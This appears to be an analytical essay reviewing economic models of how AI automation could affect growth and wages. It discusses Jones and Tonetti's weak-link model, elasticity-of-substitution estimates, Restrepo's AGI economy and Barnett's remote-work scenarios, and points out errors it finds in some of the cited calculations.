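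The results are so sensitive because they depend on the pace and σ almost entirely through one ratio, the pace divided by 1 − σ. At σ = 0.3, halving the pace lowers this ratio by more than setting σ to zero would. If the slower pace is right, most growth since 1950 came from something other than machines taking over tasks, and the steady trend provides little evidence about weak links.

The pace is also the least reliable number in the calculation. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results and said they planned to improve it. The March version still lacks error bars. Its printed prompt for the motor industry refers to the fraction of *farms* that had automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agriculture prompt. That slip may have done no harm, but I would not be surprised if a chatbot's estimate of how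 much of the economy was automated in 1957 were off by a factor of two. I trust the direction of the finding, that machines improved faster than people, much more than the 87 percent figure.

### Why do computers earn a shrinking share of income?

Computers are the clearest case of a machine that improved enormously without changing the growth trend. The share of private business income going to the owners of computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0 percent, according to Jones and Tonetti, even though firms now use vastly more computing power. Prices fell faster than use grew, as happens when σ is below 1.

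The chart supports the weak-link view, but it can't show how strong the weak links are. Suppose computers had done a fixed set of tasks since 2000, while computing grew a thousandfold relative to everything else. At σ = 0.3, their share of income would have fallen almost to zero. A fall from 4.3 to 3.0 percent would instead imply a σ of about 0.95, close to the point where weak links disappear. Jones and Tonetti can keep the low σ because computers also took over new tasks, which propped up their share. The chart fits either a high σ with fixed tasks or a low σ with a growing set of tasks, and only a separate measure of how many tasks computers took over could distinguish the two.

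### Other reasons growth might hold steady

Besides weak links, the creation of new tasks could explain the steady trend. In the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Jones's Hoover Institution slides summarize, people gain new tasks as machines take over old ones, so the automated fraction of tasks can stay constant however much automation takes place. Jones and Tonetti's method excludes this possibility because their lists contain only tasks that existed throughout the period. They treat a new activity, such as entering data into a spreadsheet, as a new way of doing an old task. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, the pattern would break only if machines took over the new tasks as well as the old ones.

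Slow adoption could also smooth out the gains. Rinehart (2026) points out in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee that the shift to electric power was not complete until the 1940s, some sixty years after the first commercial power stations. If a technology eventually raises output by 30 percent but takes fifty years to spread, it adds about half a percentage point a year to growth. Growth might look steady if several such technologies spread over overlapping periods.

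Jones also raises a gloomier possibility, that growth would have slowed without these inventions. Electricity, engines and semiconductors may each have kept growth at 2 percent for another few decades, and AI may simply do the same. The income record can't rule this out, because nobody can observe how incomes would have grown in the twentieth century without electricity.

Bayesian Investor doubts that we can learn much about AI from the historical record, because the data sets end between 2017 and 2023, too early to capture much effect from machines whose learning carries over from one task to another. The objection is fair in that the record covers narrow machines and includes none that could learn most of the remaining tasks. But the record can still show how an economy behaves while people do essential work.

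### One lost occupation and twenty million lost horses

Few occupations have disappeared because of automation. The economist James Bessen compared the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census with those that still existed in 2010. Some had disappeared because demand for them fell, as with boardinghouse keepers, and a few because their technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Bessen attributed only one disappearance, that of the elevator operator, mainly to automation.

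If Jones and Tonetti's estimates are roughly right, machines took over more than half of the tasks that people were still doing in 1950 over roughly the same period. Automation therefore took over parts of nearly every job but eliminated almost none entirely. Computers likewise changed jobs without replacing the people in them. Almost half of US workers used a keyboard at work by 1993, Quartz (2026) reports, but people still made the judgments and handled ambiguous cases. Bessen's count does understate the change, because an occupation stays on the list even if most of its workers leave, as farm laborers did. How many workers remain depends largely on how much more customers buy as the product gets cheaper. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) traces this effect through the history of textiles, steel and cars.

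Tractors eventually took over all the farm work that horses did. In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that human labor might become less important, as horses had after tractors arrived. US farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the mid-1910s and about 3 million by 1960. The change was gradual. Daniel Gross's study of how the tractor spread, which Rinehart cites, found that early tractors could do only a narrow range of work. They pulled plows well but were poor at weeding between rows of corn, so a corn farmer who bought one still had to feed horses. The farmer could sell the team only when tractors became general-purpose machines.

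Horses are the best historical example of a threshold at nearly full substitution, yet US growth stayed on trend as machines replaced them. Horses accounted for a small part of the economy's costs, and a farmer still had to drive the tractor. Human labor, by contrast, receives about two-thirds of all income. People can also move to other tasks when a machine takes over theirs, while horses could do little but pull and carry.

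### The Industrial Revolution

The steady trend covers the United States since about 1870. Before that, growth in Britain sped up greatly while machines did only a small part of the work. By most reconstructions, British income per person grew by roughly 0.2 percent a year in the centuries before 1700. Growth reached about half a percent in the early 1800s, passed 1 percent around the middle of the century, and never returned to the old rate. By then machines had taken over spinning, then weaving, and a good deal of pumping and hauling, but most people still farmed, built, cooked and cleaned largely by hand.

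The acceleration of growth during the Industrial Revolution is the strongest historical evidence against the claim that only full substitution can change the trend. It is not conclusive, because historians disagree about how much of the acceleration came from machinery rather than better science, wider trade or cheap coal. The gains were also slow to reach some workers. Cotton textiles became one of Britain's largest industries, but weavers' real wages did not rise for decades (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*).

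Jones and Tonetti's accounting suggests how partial automation could have raised growth. In their equation, TFP growth equals the rate at which people and general methods improve, plus capital's share of income times the gap between how fast machines and people improve. Before the Industrial Revolution, tools improved about as slowly as the people who used them, so the gap added almost nothing. Once machines began to improve every year, the gap became a lasting source of growth, long before machines did most of the work. With capital's share now at 42 percent, each additional percentage point in the gap would add about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, for as long as machines took over new tasks quickly enough to keep that share from falling.

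## What happens to growth when every task can be automated?

The Industrial Revolution raised growth, but people remained essential to nearly everything the economy made. If machines could do every task, capital's share of income would reach 100 percent and the number of workers would no longer limit output. Firms can't mass-produce workers, but they could use each year's output to build more machines and expand the next year's capacity.

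Aghion, Jones and Jones set out both regimes in 2017. In their model, people and machines never get better at any given task, and only the number of tasks machines do changes. Suppose machines take over a fixed fraction, θ, of the remaining human tasks each year. As capital accumulates, labor becomes the scarce input, and output grows with the effective supply of labor. That supply grows by θ/(1 − σ) a year because workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, a formula that appears in Jones's Hoover Institution slides. At the historical pace of automation, this adds 2.4 points to annual growth, the same boost as in the previous section. The boost lasts forever, even when people do only one task in a thousand, but it gets bigger only if automation speeds up. If machines took over 4 percent of the remaining tasks each year, it would be 5.7 points.

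Suppose machines do every task, and a dollar of capital yields 40 cents of output a year, the ratio at which Jones and Tonetti start their simulations. If firms invest 20 percent of output, each dollar of capital pays for 8 cents of new capital a year, while 5 cents' worth wears out. Capital and output then grow 3 percent a year, whether or not the population grows. If machines improve until a dollar of capital yields 80 cents, capital grows 11 percent a year, and at $1.60 it grows 27 percent. If machines improve by about 4 percent a year, as in the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, each doubling of output per dollar of capital takes roughly 17 years.

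Research could change in the same way. Scientists produce ideas, so the number of scientists limits technical progress. If machines do all research and production, extra output funds more research, better ideas raise output again, and growth can explode. In some versions of the model, income becomes infinite by a finite date. In a real economy, some limit that the model leaves out, such as land or energy, would prevent this.

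### Three endings for human work

Jones and Tonetti let both machines and people improve, and then ask what happens to the last tasks on the list. They consider three possibilities:

| What happens to human tasks | Capital's share of income in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| People always keep a few percent of tasks | Falls to zero | Falls to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year |
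| The human share shrinks toward zero but never gets there | Stays near 36% | Rises, and may or may not explode |
| Machines can do every task by some finite date | Rises to 100% | Explodes |

If people permanently keep a few tasks, they eventually receive all the income, even though machines do nearly all the work. Growth is eventually slower than it is today, because the remaining tasks can speed up only as people get better at them. Incomes would still be far higher than now because of the one-time gain from automating the other tasks.

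When machines can do every task, firms automate the last human task once wages are high enough to make a machine cheaper. Output then depends only on capital and its productivity, as in the 40-cent example.

Jones and Tonetti use the intermediate ending as the baseline in their simulations. Machines never become any good at the last task, but people do fewer and fewer tasks. They constructed examples of this kind in which growth explodes and others in which it doesn't.

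### What do the simulations show?

In the simulated economy, firms spend a fixed fraction of output on research, which produces new ideas. A 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas makes machines about 4 percent more productive and people half a percent more productive. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. Weak links and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slow it.

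The model gives different forecasts under two sets of assumptions. The first continues the historical pattern in US private business, where machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above the old trend. The second assumes that the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry did, with machines outpacing people by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth then exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

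The faster simulation starts with growth at 4.2 percent, about double the actual rate, so it is safer to read its dates as elapsed time. Growth passes 6 percent about ten years after the whole economy begins to improve like computers, and the explosion comes after about forty. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives a more conventional forecast for 2026 to 2030. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

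Jones says growth could explode, "but slowly". The results have changed somewhat between versions. The slow case, in which past patterns continue, has barely moved. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti estimated that income in 2060 would be 19 percent above trend. They lowered this to 13 percent in March, and Jones's slides from May put it at 15 percent. The fast case, which the slides rename "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has become faster. Growth in that case now starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 13 percent, which Bayesian Investor dates to 2040.

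### Will growth explode if past patterns continue?

Jones and Tonetti reduce this question to one number, Φ. When income rises by 1 percent, research spending rises with it, ideas accumulate, and income eventually rises by another Φ percent. If Φ is below 1, each round of increases is smaller than the last and growth settles at a steady rate of Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, the rounds get bigger and growth explodes.

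The estimates of Φ are 0.95 for the historical pattern and about 2 for the computer industry. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, long-run growth would be 19 percent a year with the population growing 1 percent a year. The economy approaches that rate very slowly, so growth is still only 2.5 percent in 2075.

Small changes in the inputs greatly change the results of the historical case. In Jones and Tonetti's shortcut formula, Φ depends on the pace of automation, which they took from ChatGPT. If the true pace was half their estimate, Φ falls to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3 percent a year. But their formula for capital's long-run share of income gives 41 percent with the parameters they print, not the 36 percent they report. With 41 percent, Φ is about 1.1 and growth explodes. The January version also had Φ above 1. We therefore can't tell from the historical record whether continued automation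 eventually leads to a growth explosion, very fast steady growth, or something close to the current trend.

### Why do the futures look the same for decades?

The three endings lead to completely different economies, yet Jones and Tonetti find that if past patterns continue, their growth paths will be indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If people always keep 3 percent of tasks, that limit doesn't affect growth until the human share gets near 3 percent. By their estimates, people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remainder each year, the human share would take about 109 years to fall to 3 percent. In the simulation the pace of automation rises, so the share reaches the limit somewhat sooner. At the computer industry's pace of roughly 4 percent a year, it would take about 45 years.

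GDP statistics in 2050 might therefore give no evidence about whether some work will always need people. Growth also rises for decades in all three futures, including the one in which full substitution never happens. In the fast case, growth passes 6 percent around 2030, when people would still do roughly 14 percent of tasks. Fast enough automation could thus raise growth above its old trend even with only partial substitution.

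All of this depends on how hard the remaining tasks are to automate. Jones and Tonetti chose a curve for how good machines are at each task and fitted it to their estimates for 1950 to 2023. For the tasks that people still do, the curve is an extrapolation. In that part of the curve, halving the share of tasks that people do requires the machines' cost advantage over people to grow about elevenfold, through better machines, cheaper capital or higher wages. Growth accelerates slowly because of this long tail of tasks that are hard to automate.

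Bayesian Investor rejects the long tail. He expects general-purpose robots to work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He thinks σ stops mattering once no weak link is human, and that later limits on growth will be more like an energy shortage. He also thinks Jones and Tonetti's model would produce his forecast under his assumptions, so the dispute is more about what machines will be able to do than about economics.

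A system whose skills carry over between tasks would flatten the curve, since learning to wire a renovated building would help it learn to plumb one. But Bayesian Investor's evidence comes mostly from AI's progress on cognitive work, and he only asserts that the pattern extends to physical work. Jones points to self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years since a 2005 race organized by DARPA, the US defense research agency, even though driving is a single physical task that has attracted a great deal of money. The comparison is imperfect because most of those years came before today's general-purpose models, but it is a reason to doubt that robots will be able to run a kindergarten by 2030.

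### Could some work stay human without slowing growth?

Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential. In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) drops that assumption. He studies an economy after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough computing power, or compute. This includes physical work, since computers can control machines. Compute keeps growing but is limited at any moment, so the economy has to allocate it among tasks.

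Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, and supplementary work. Output can't keep growing without limit unless bottleneck work also expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while the economy grows, without its price rising out of control. He suggests that hospitality, literature, crafts, judicial work and perhaps academic economics are supplementary. These examples are only illustrative, and judicial work is a doubtful one, since a growing economy would presumably have more contracts to dispute.

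He proves that compute eventually does all the bottleneck work. If people specialized in a few bottlenecks while computers handled the others, as trading countries specialize in different goods, the human part would stay the same size while everything else expanded, and would hold the rest back. Firms would therefore add compute to that part as well. People may still help with bottleneck work, but growth no longer depends on them.

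Supplementary work can stay entirely human because the compute needed to replace people would be more valuable elsewhere. Baumol's quintet kept getting more expensive because factory wages kept rising. In Restrepo's economy, those wages stop rising as output grows, so the price of a concert levels off. The quintet can keep playing without taking a growing share of the economy's spending.

So for growth to break with the past, machines would have to do every task that growth depends on, but not every task that people are paid to do. It is hard to know in advance which tasks growth depends on. Restrepo says this will depend on future preferences and the available alternatives.

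### What would people earn?

The clerk in the earlier example posts 100 invoices an hour for $30. If the compute to post them costs $5, no firm will pay the clerk more than $5 an hour for posting. Today the clerk can move to a task that computers can't do, and may earn more there. After AGI, the cost of compute limits what firms will pay for every task. The clerk does best by choosing the task where a person saves the most compute, and the wage approaches the value of that compute. The wage stays above zero because compute is scarce.

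Once every task can be automated in Restrepo's basic model, an extra unit of compute eventually adds a fixed amount to output, so wages level off while the economy keeps growing, and labor's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo assumes that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and cites an estimate that total compute could eventually reach 10^54. Even at the high figure, ten billion brains come to 10^28, a negligible fraction of that total.

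Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, while eight billion human brains, at the low estimate of 10^16 each, come to 8 × 10^25. If compute doubled every year, it would take about 16 years to catch up. AI systems don't have to imitate a whole brain to do a job, so this comparison may overstate how much compute they need. But it suggests that compute could be scarce, and human work correspondingly valuable, for some time after AGI arrived.

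Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than before AGI. Suppose a small, representative group of workers set up a zone without AGI and produced things as they did before AGI. They would earn at least their old wages. If they earned less than that in the wider economy, moving them to the zone would raise total output, which can't happen if markets already use everyone efficiently. Individual workers can still lose. The argument requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that a zone that needed farmland or electricity would have to outbid data centers for them. He thinks the problem is limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and other inputs.

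The path to this economy could be smooth or rough. If compute is the constraint, tasks are automated gradually, total wages rise, and workers have time to move. If the constraint is knowing how to automate each task, there is already enough compute when a breakthrough comes, and pay can drop suddenly. Pay falls most when a worker's last remaining task is automated, because until then only people with that skill could supply something essential. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, thinks the present looks more like the rough path and sees a similar scarcity premium in the building trades. Construction workers on data centers earn an average of about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 percent more than those on other projects.

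Restrepo finds less dramatic growth than Jones and Tonetti do. When AGI also does science, output grows at the growth rate of compute multiplied by (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows 20 percent a year and β is 3, output grows about 27 percent a year, which is steady but more than ten times the historical rate. His equations imply that wages rise in this version too, because better technology makes each unit of compute more productive, but wages still fall further and further behind output.

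Growth stays steady in Restrepo's model because he assumes that compute grows at a constant rate, however rich the economy becomes. In Jones and Tonetti's model, greater output pays for more capital, which raises output further. If a richer economy built data centers faster, Restrepo's model would have the same feedback, and growth could explode. His finding that some work can stay human doesn't depend on the assumption of constant compute growth.

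### What if physical work stays out of reach?

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, replies that some physical bottleneck tasks may never be automated. Controlling a robot hand in real time can take far more compute than answering a difficult question. If even one essential physical task cannot be automated, labor keeps a positive share of income however much compute there is. If compute stops growing, labor can also keep a positive share when such tasks can be automated but need a very large amount of compute.

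Bara describes this as relaxing Restrepo's assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate, but Restrepo's model already lets the compute cost vary by task. The two disagree about whether that cost can be infinite, which Restrepo rules out.

Bara's main result also describes a mild bottleneck, because he combines cognitive and physical work with σ equal to 1. Output can then grow without limit even when only the cognitive part expands. If each part has half the weight, output grows half as fast as compute, and labor's share settles at half. With σ below 1 and people as the only source of physical work, growth would instead fall to the rate at which people improve, as in Jones and Tonetti's future with permanent human tasks. If Bara is right about robots, growth could therefore be much slower than his example suggests.

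Bara also gives a numerical example in which machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. These dates are unreliable. He starts with 10^22 operations a year as the world's AI compute, but elsewhere gives the same figure per second, which is about 30 million times as much. Correcting this brings the date for physical work forward to about six years. But the example includes only half a million full-time workers, and with a thousand times as many, automating physical work would take roughly 35 years longer. These problems don't undermine the argument that an essential task might resist automation, but the example gives no useful estimate of how long that would last.

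### Do people train their own replacements?

Machines might also learn the remaining tasks from the people doing them. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), each task performed by a person or a machine generates data that makes machines better at that task. Each additional piece of data helps less than the one before.

If tasks are complements, this process always ends in full automation. If machines stopped at 90 percent of tasks, they would keep getting better and cheaper at those tasks, so capital would become very cheap compared with labor. Meanwhile, people would keep producing data by doing the other 10 percent. Eventually there would be enough data for machines to learn those tasks and do them for less than people charge. In this model, Jones and Tonetti's future with permanent human tasks can't occur.

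With a fixed amount of capital, automation becomes very slow toward the end. The human share of tasks falls as a power of time, much more slowly than the steady percentage decline in the historical data. If the share were proportional to one over the number of years elapsed, and it took ten years to fall from 20 to 10 percent, it would take another twenty years to reach 5 percent and forty more to reach 2.5. People keep the remaining tasks because their labor is still cheaper than machines, even where machines could do the work. When capital can also accumulate, Farboodi and colleagues find that growth explodes in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements and extra data helps very little.

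When tasks are complements, wages rise at first and then stagnate. Complementarity usually protects workers, because the economy needs more of whatever machines can't do. Here, people meet that need by doing more of the scarce tasks, which generates the data machines need to take them over. If tasks are easy enough to substitute for one another, capital can stay concentrated in the tasks with the most data, automation remains partial, and wages can grow without limit.

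Farboodi and colleagues find that no task stays human forever partly because they assume that data helps machines at least a little with every task, and that machines can keep improving without limit as data accumulates. That is reasonable for driving, where a car can record each trip. But someone caring for a patient with dementia through the night generates little data that a machine could use unless somebody records the visit, which families might not allow.

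## How easily can the economy work around tasks AI cannot do?

Machines may never take over some work, such as caring for a patient with dementia through the night. How much this would hold back the rest of the economy depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links largely explain the disagreement between economists and AI optimists. AI researchers and company leaders expect large effects on growth within decades or even years, while economists publish papers in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040.

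Nobody has measured σ across tasks directly. Economists have instead measured how easily firms replace labor with capital, and Jones and Tonetti infer σ from those estimates.

### How easily do firms replace workers with machines?

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. With each study weighted equally, the average was 0.9, close to the value of 1 that many economic models assume for convenience.

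They think this average is much too high. Estimates from noisy data should scatter evenly around the truth, but in the published studies the noisier estimates tended to be larger, which suggests that researchers left many of the low ones unpublished. Correcting for this brings the average down to 0.5. Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to studies that compared industries instead of whole countries, and to studies that looked at how firms' use of capital responds to its rental price as well as how hiring responds to wages. This lowered the estimate to 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval that reaches 0.6. They acknowledge that choosing the best methods is subjective.

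Studies that follow one economy over time also cannot easily show why firms use more machines. If wages rise for twenty years while firms install more machines, the firms may be replacing expensive workers, or the machines may have improved. Three economists proved in 1978 that records of output, inputs and what each input adds to output cannot separate these explanations without further assumptions.

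Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, got around this by comparing US factories in places with different wages. To avoid confusing cheap labor with better technology, they used only the wage differences that came from outside influences such as the local climate. Within a single factory, the elasticity was between 0.3 and 0.5. For manufacturing as a whole it was between 0.5 and 0.7, because customers respond as well. When wages rise, goods from highly automated factories become relatively cheap, and people buy more of them. In their simplest model, the two responses combine like this:

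overall elasticity = (1 − χ) × elasticity within a factory + χ × elasticity of customer demand

Here χ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much factories differ in the share of costs they spend on machines. If the elasticity within factories is 0.4, the demand elasticity is 4 and χ is 0.05, the overall elasticity is 0.58. Customers' responses account for about a third of it, close to the share Oberfield and Raval find.

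Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, found that the productivity of capital and the productivity of labor trade off against each other, and suggested that the reallocation of tasks might explain this. Jones and Tonetti report Young's estimates of the elasticity as around 0.4 to 0.5. A few well-known economists have found values above 1. Oberfield and Raval list 1.3 to 1.6 from Thomas Piketty and 1.25 from a study of capital prices across countries, the kind of comparison Gechert and colleagues trust least.

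These differences matter a lot for AI. The table uses each estimate as if it were σ in Jones and Tonetti's example, where machines become infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of GDP and nothing else changes.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Output afterward (1 = before) |
|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues, preferred methods | 0.3 | 1.19 |
| Young | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.31 to 1.50 |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected only for publication bias | 0.5 | 1.50 |
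| Oberfield and Raval, US manufacturing | 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.50 to 2.58 |
| Gechert and colleagues, uncorrected average | 0.9 | 38 |

### Why might σ be lower than these estimates?

When its clerks' wages rise, a firm can change the proportions of its tasks, for instance by posting invoices less often, or it can give the posting to a program. Estimates of capital-labor substitution include both responses, but σ measures only the change in proportions, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as an upper limit on σ. Their value of 0.3 is at the limit set by the preferred estimate from Gechert and colleagues and well below the range for US manufacturing.

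Jones and Tonetti's reasoning is sound within their model but less secure when applied to AI. The estimates describe substitution between the tasks that machines already do and those that people still do. AI would make different tasks cheap, such as drafting contracts, and the question is whether more contract drafting can make up for a shortage of plumbing. Jones and Tonetti's formula uses the same elasticity of substitution, σ, for every pair of tasks. If contract drafting and plumbing substitute for each other more easily than, say, lifting and steering, the upper limit does not apply.

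Computers may also differ from other machines. Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, estimated substitution separately for different kinds of capital in a panel of European countries. Information technology and intellectual property together were easy substitutes for labor, with an elasticity above 1, while traditional capital such as buildings and machinery was a complement. AI belongs with the first group. The estimate doesn't show that σ is above 1, since computers may replace labor mainly by taking over new tasks. But for the kind of capital closest to AI, it puts the upper limit on σ too high to tell us much.

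The elasticity also depends on how long the economy has to adjust. When Oberfield and Raval let the available technology shift in response to wages, the elasticity was between their baseline and 1. An estimate based on a few years of adjustment may therefore be a poor guide to what happens over a few decades.

### What if AI did all remote work?

Matthew Barnett took a more direct approach in a 2025 study for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. He asked how much US output would grow if AI could do all the work people can do from home with a computer and an internet connection.

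To estimate how much work can be done remotely, Barnett had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every job task in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations, as remote or not. He checked a small random sample by hand. The model labeled 34 percent of tasks as remote, but all five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13 percent of occupations.

An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman, done for the pandemic, found that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home. Barnett suggests that the pandemic temporarily lowered standards for remote services. Dingel and Neiman also found that these jobs paid 46 percent of all wages, which implies that they paid about 45 percent more on average than other jobs. Barnett's 34 percent counts every task equally. If remote tasks paid the same premium, they would account for about 43 percent of pay, and automating them would be worth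 more than he calculates.

Barnett then tried two methods of estimating σ between remote and other work. The first used the pandemic, when US output fell by only about 9 percent between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, even though roughly a third of workers had switched to working from home. He reasoned that output should have fallen much further if remote and in-person work were strong complements. The second method, fitting the production function to US data since 2008, gave a σ of 12.9, which he says to take "with a huge grain of salt".

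The number probably doesn't measure substitution between tasks. An accountant who works from home does the same tasks in a different place. The switch to remote work is good evidence that many tasks never needed an office, but it does little to show that more accounting can make up for fewer bricklayers. The tasks that moved home were also the easiest to move, and government relief payments supported spending during the switch.

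Barnett raises a similar objection but thinks it makes little difference, because a larger share of remote tasks would also mean a larger gain from automating them. But the two explanations imply very different gains in output. If half of all work were remote and σ were 0.5, unlimited remote work would double output, or triple it if half the displaced workers found in-person jobs. With σ at 10, output could grow thirtyfold or more.

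Barnett's other method used proxies for the missing number. Remote jobs tend to need a college education, so he looked at substitution between skilled and unskilled workers. A review of 682 estimates pointed to a value near 4, but the research is not settled. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021) found that estimates are systematically larger when researchers ignore how wages and employment affect each other. For a pessimistic case, Barnett used substitution between food and everything else, which economists often set around 0.5. He calls this a lower bound, but several of the capital-labor estimates are as low or lower.

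Barnett also assumed that half of the displaced remote workers would move into other jobs. The table uses his formula and his 34 percent share to show what happens when remote work grows a hundredfold. The σ of 0.3 and the column in which nobody moves are additions to his two scenarios.

| σ between remote and other work | Output if nobody moves | Output if half the displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
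| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 31 | 31 |

Barnett considers a doubling of output highly likely and a tenfold rise probable. Over a decade, a doubling would mean average growth of more than 7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise more than 25 percent. The doubling depends as much on displaced workers finding new jobs as on σ. If σ is 0.3, moving half of them into new jobs raises output about as much as increasing σ to 0.5 with nobody moving. But his formula leaves out capital, so it overstates what these workers could produce without extra tools and buildings.

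### Can a high σ fall as AI becomes abundant?

A reply to Barnett showed that growth might still hit a ceiling even if the elasticity of substitution, σ, were 10 today. σ describes small changes from the present position, and it may not stay the same when one kind of work grows a thousandfold.

The reply adds a layer of firms between workers and customers. Accounting firms use three-quarters remote work and one-quarter in-person work, bricklaying firms use the opposite mix, and neither can change its proportions. Customers switch very easily between the two firms' products. At first, cheap remote work lowers the price of accounting, customers switch to it, and σ for the economy as a whole is about 10. In-person workers follow the customers to the accounting firms. Once nearly all of them have moved, the accounting firms can't hire the in-person workers they need to grow. σ then falls to almost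 zero, and output stops growing at about 2.3 times its starting level.

This example is extreme because it requires customers to switch from walls to tax returns in response to very small price changes, with an elasticity of 44 between the two products. The example proves only that a ceiling is possible when today's σ is high. A more realistic version would have thousands of kinds of firms, and the ceiling would depend on which of them need people on site.

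By the same arithmetic, a σ that is low today can also rise. Suppose the two kinds of firm are equally large, accounting is 98 percent remote and building is 2 percent remote. Customers want both products in nearly fixed proportions, with an elasticity of 0.3. This time, each firm can replace in-person work with remote work fairly easily, with an elasticity of 3. By Oberfield and Raval's formula, σ for the whole economy is about 0.5 today, in line with the capital-labor studies. If σ stayed there, unlimited remote work would only double output. In the two-layer version, a hundredfold increase in remote work raises output about fifteenfold, because builders increasingly replace in-person work with it, perhaps by having AI design houses that need far fewer hours on site.

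So an estimate of σ is a reasonable guide to the effects of modest changes in how much AI can do, but a weak guide to the effects of very large ones. Those depend on whether the firms that rely most on people can find ways to need fewer of them.

### Why the bottlenecks might be weaker

Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, objects that Jones assumes production needs a fixed set of tasks. He allows that something might prevent the automation of dementia care or professional sports, but doesn't think growth requires either. He thinks a company that wants to expand needs energy, factories and machines. He disagrees with Jones mostly about how soon robots will match people, not about the estimates of σ.

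Producers can also redesign the work so that machines can do it. Mechanical harvesters used to crush tomatoes, so in the 1960s breeders in California developed a firmer tomato that ripened all at once and could be picked by machine.

Jones and Tonetti partly answer this, because their model treats a redesign as a new way of doing an old task. The tougher tomato makes machines better at the old task of harvesting, so it speeds up automation and leaves σ unchanged. They also explored a version in which inventors create new goods that need new tasks, and many of the predictions stayed the same.

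Jones and Tonetti's model cannot represent a task that disappears. When a bank closes its branches and moves customers to an app, it no longer needs tellers or anyone to clean the lobby, even though no machine has learned to clean it. If producers can often drop the tasks that machines find hardest, the long tail of human work will be shorter than a fixed list of tasks suggests. Jones and Tonetti's own list could not show this because it left out any task that producers had dropped.

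Customers accept some redesigned products and not others. Barnett contrasts two earlier cases. As farming became more productive, people bought only a little more food, and agriculture shrank to 1 or 2 percent of US GDP. When British mills made cloth cheap, people bought so much more of it that textiles became one of the country's main industries. If legal advice became cheap, demand for it could grow a little or a lot. Most people buy very little of it now and might want far more, but they would presumably not want a hundred times as many wills.

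This effect could be counted twice. Oberfield and Raval's range of 0.5 to 0.7 already includes customers switching toward goods from automated factories, so an optimist can cite consumer switching as a reason for a higher σ only if they start from the range of 0.3 to 0.5 within a single factory.

The movement of workers also supports the optimists' view, as the table of Barnett's scenarios shows, though it raises the ceiling without changing σ.

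### Why the bottlenecks might be stronger

A law can make a task impossible to work around. Suppose the law requires a licensed accountant to spend an hour a month reviewing each client's books. An accountant who works 160 hours a month can then serve at most 160 clients, however fast the software is. Nothing can substitute for that hour, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) between it and the rest of the work is zero. Economists' estimates of σ come mostly from industries where firms are free to replace workers with machines whenever it is profitable, so they probably understate this kind of bottleneck in medicine, law and finance.

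Legal bottlenecks can vanish quickly because a legislature can repeal a rule in a day. Doctors began seeing patients by video during the pandemic, as Barnett notes, when the alternative was often no appointment. The quality of care may have suffered in ways that GDP doesn't measure.

Physical work is harder to change by decree. By Barnett's count, two-thirds of job tasks must be done in person, and most occupations mix them with remote tasks. A site manager who spends the morning on schedules and the afternoon checking the concrete can't easily hand over one half of the job, because the inspection informs the schedule. Substitution within such a job may be harder than substitution between firms. Bara assumes that some physical tasks are essential but doesn't estimate how many.

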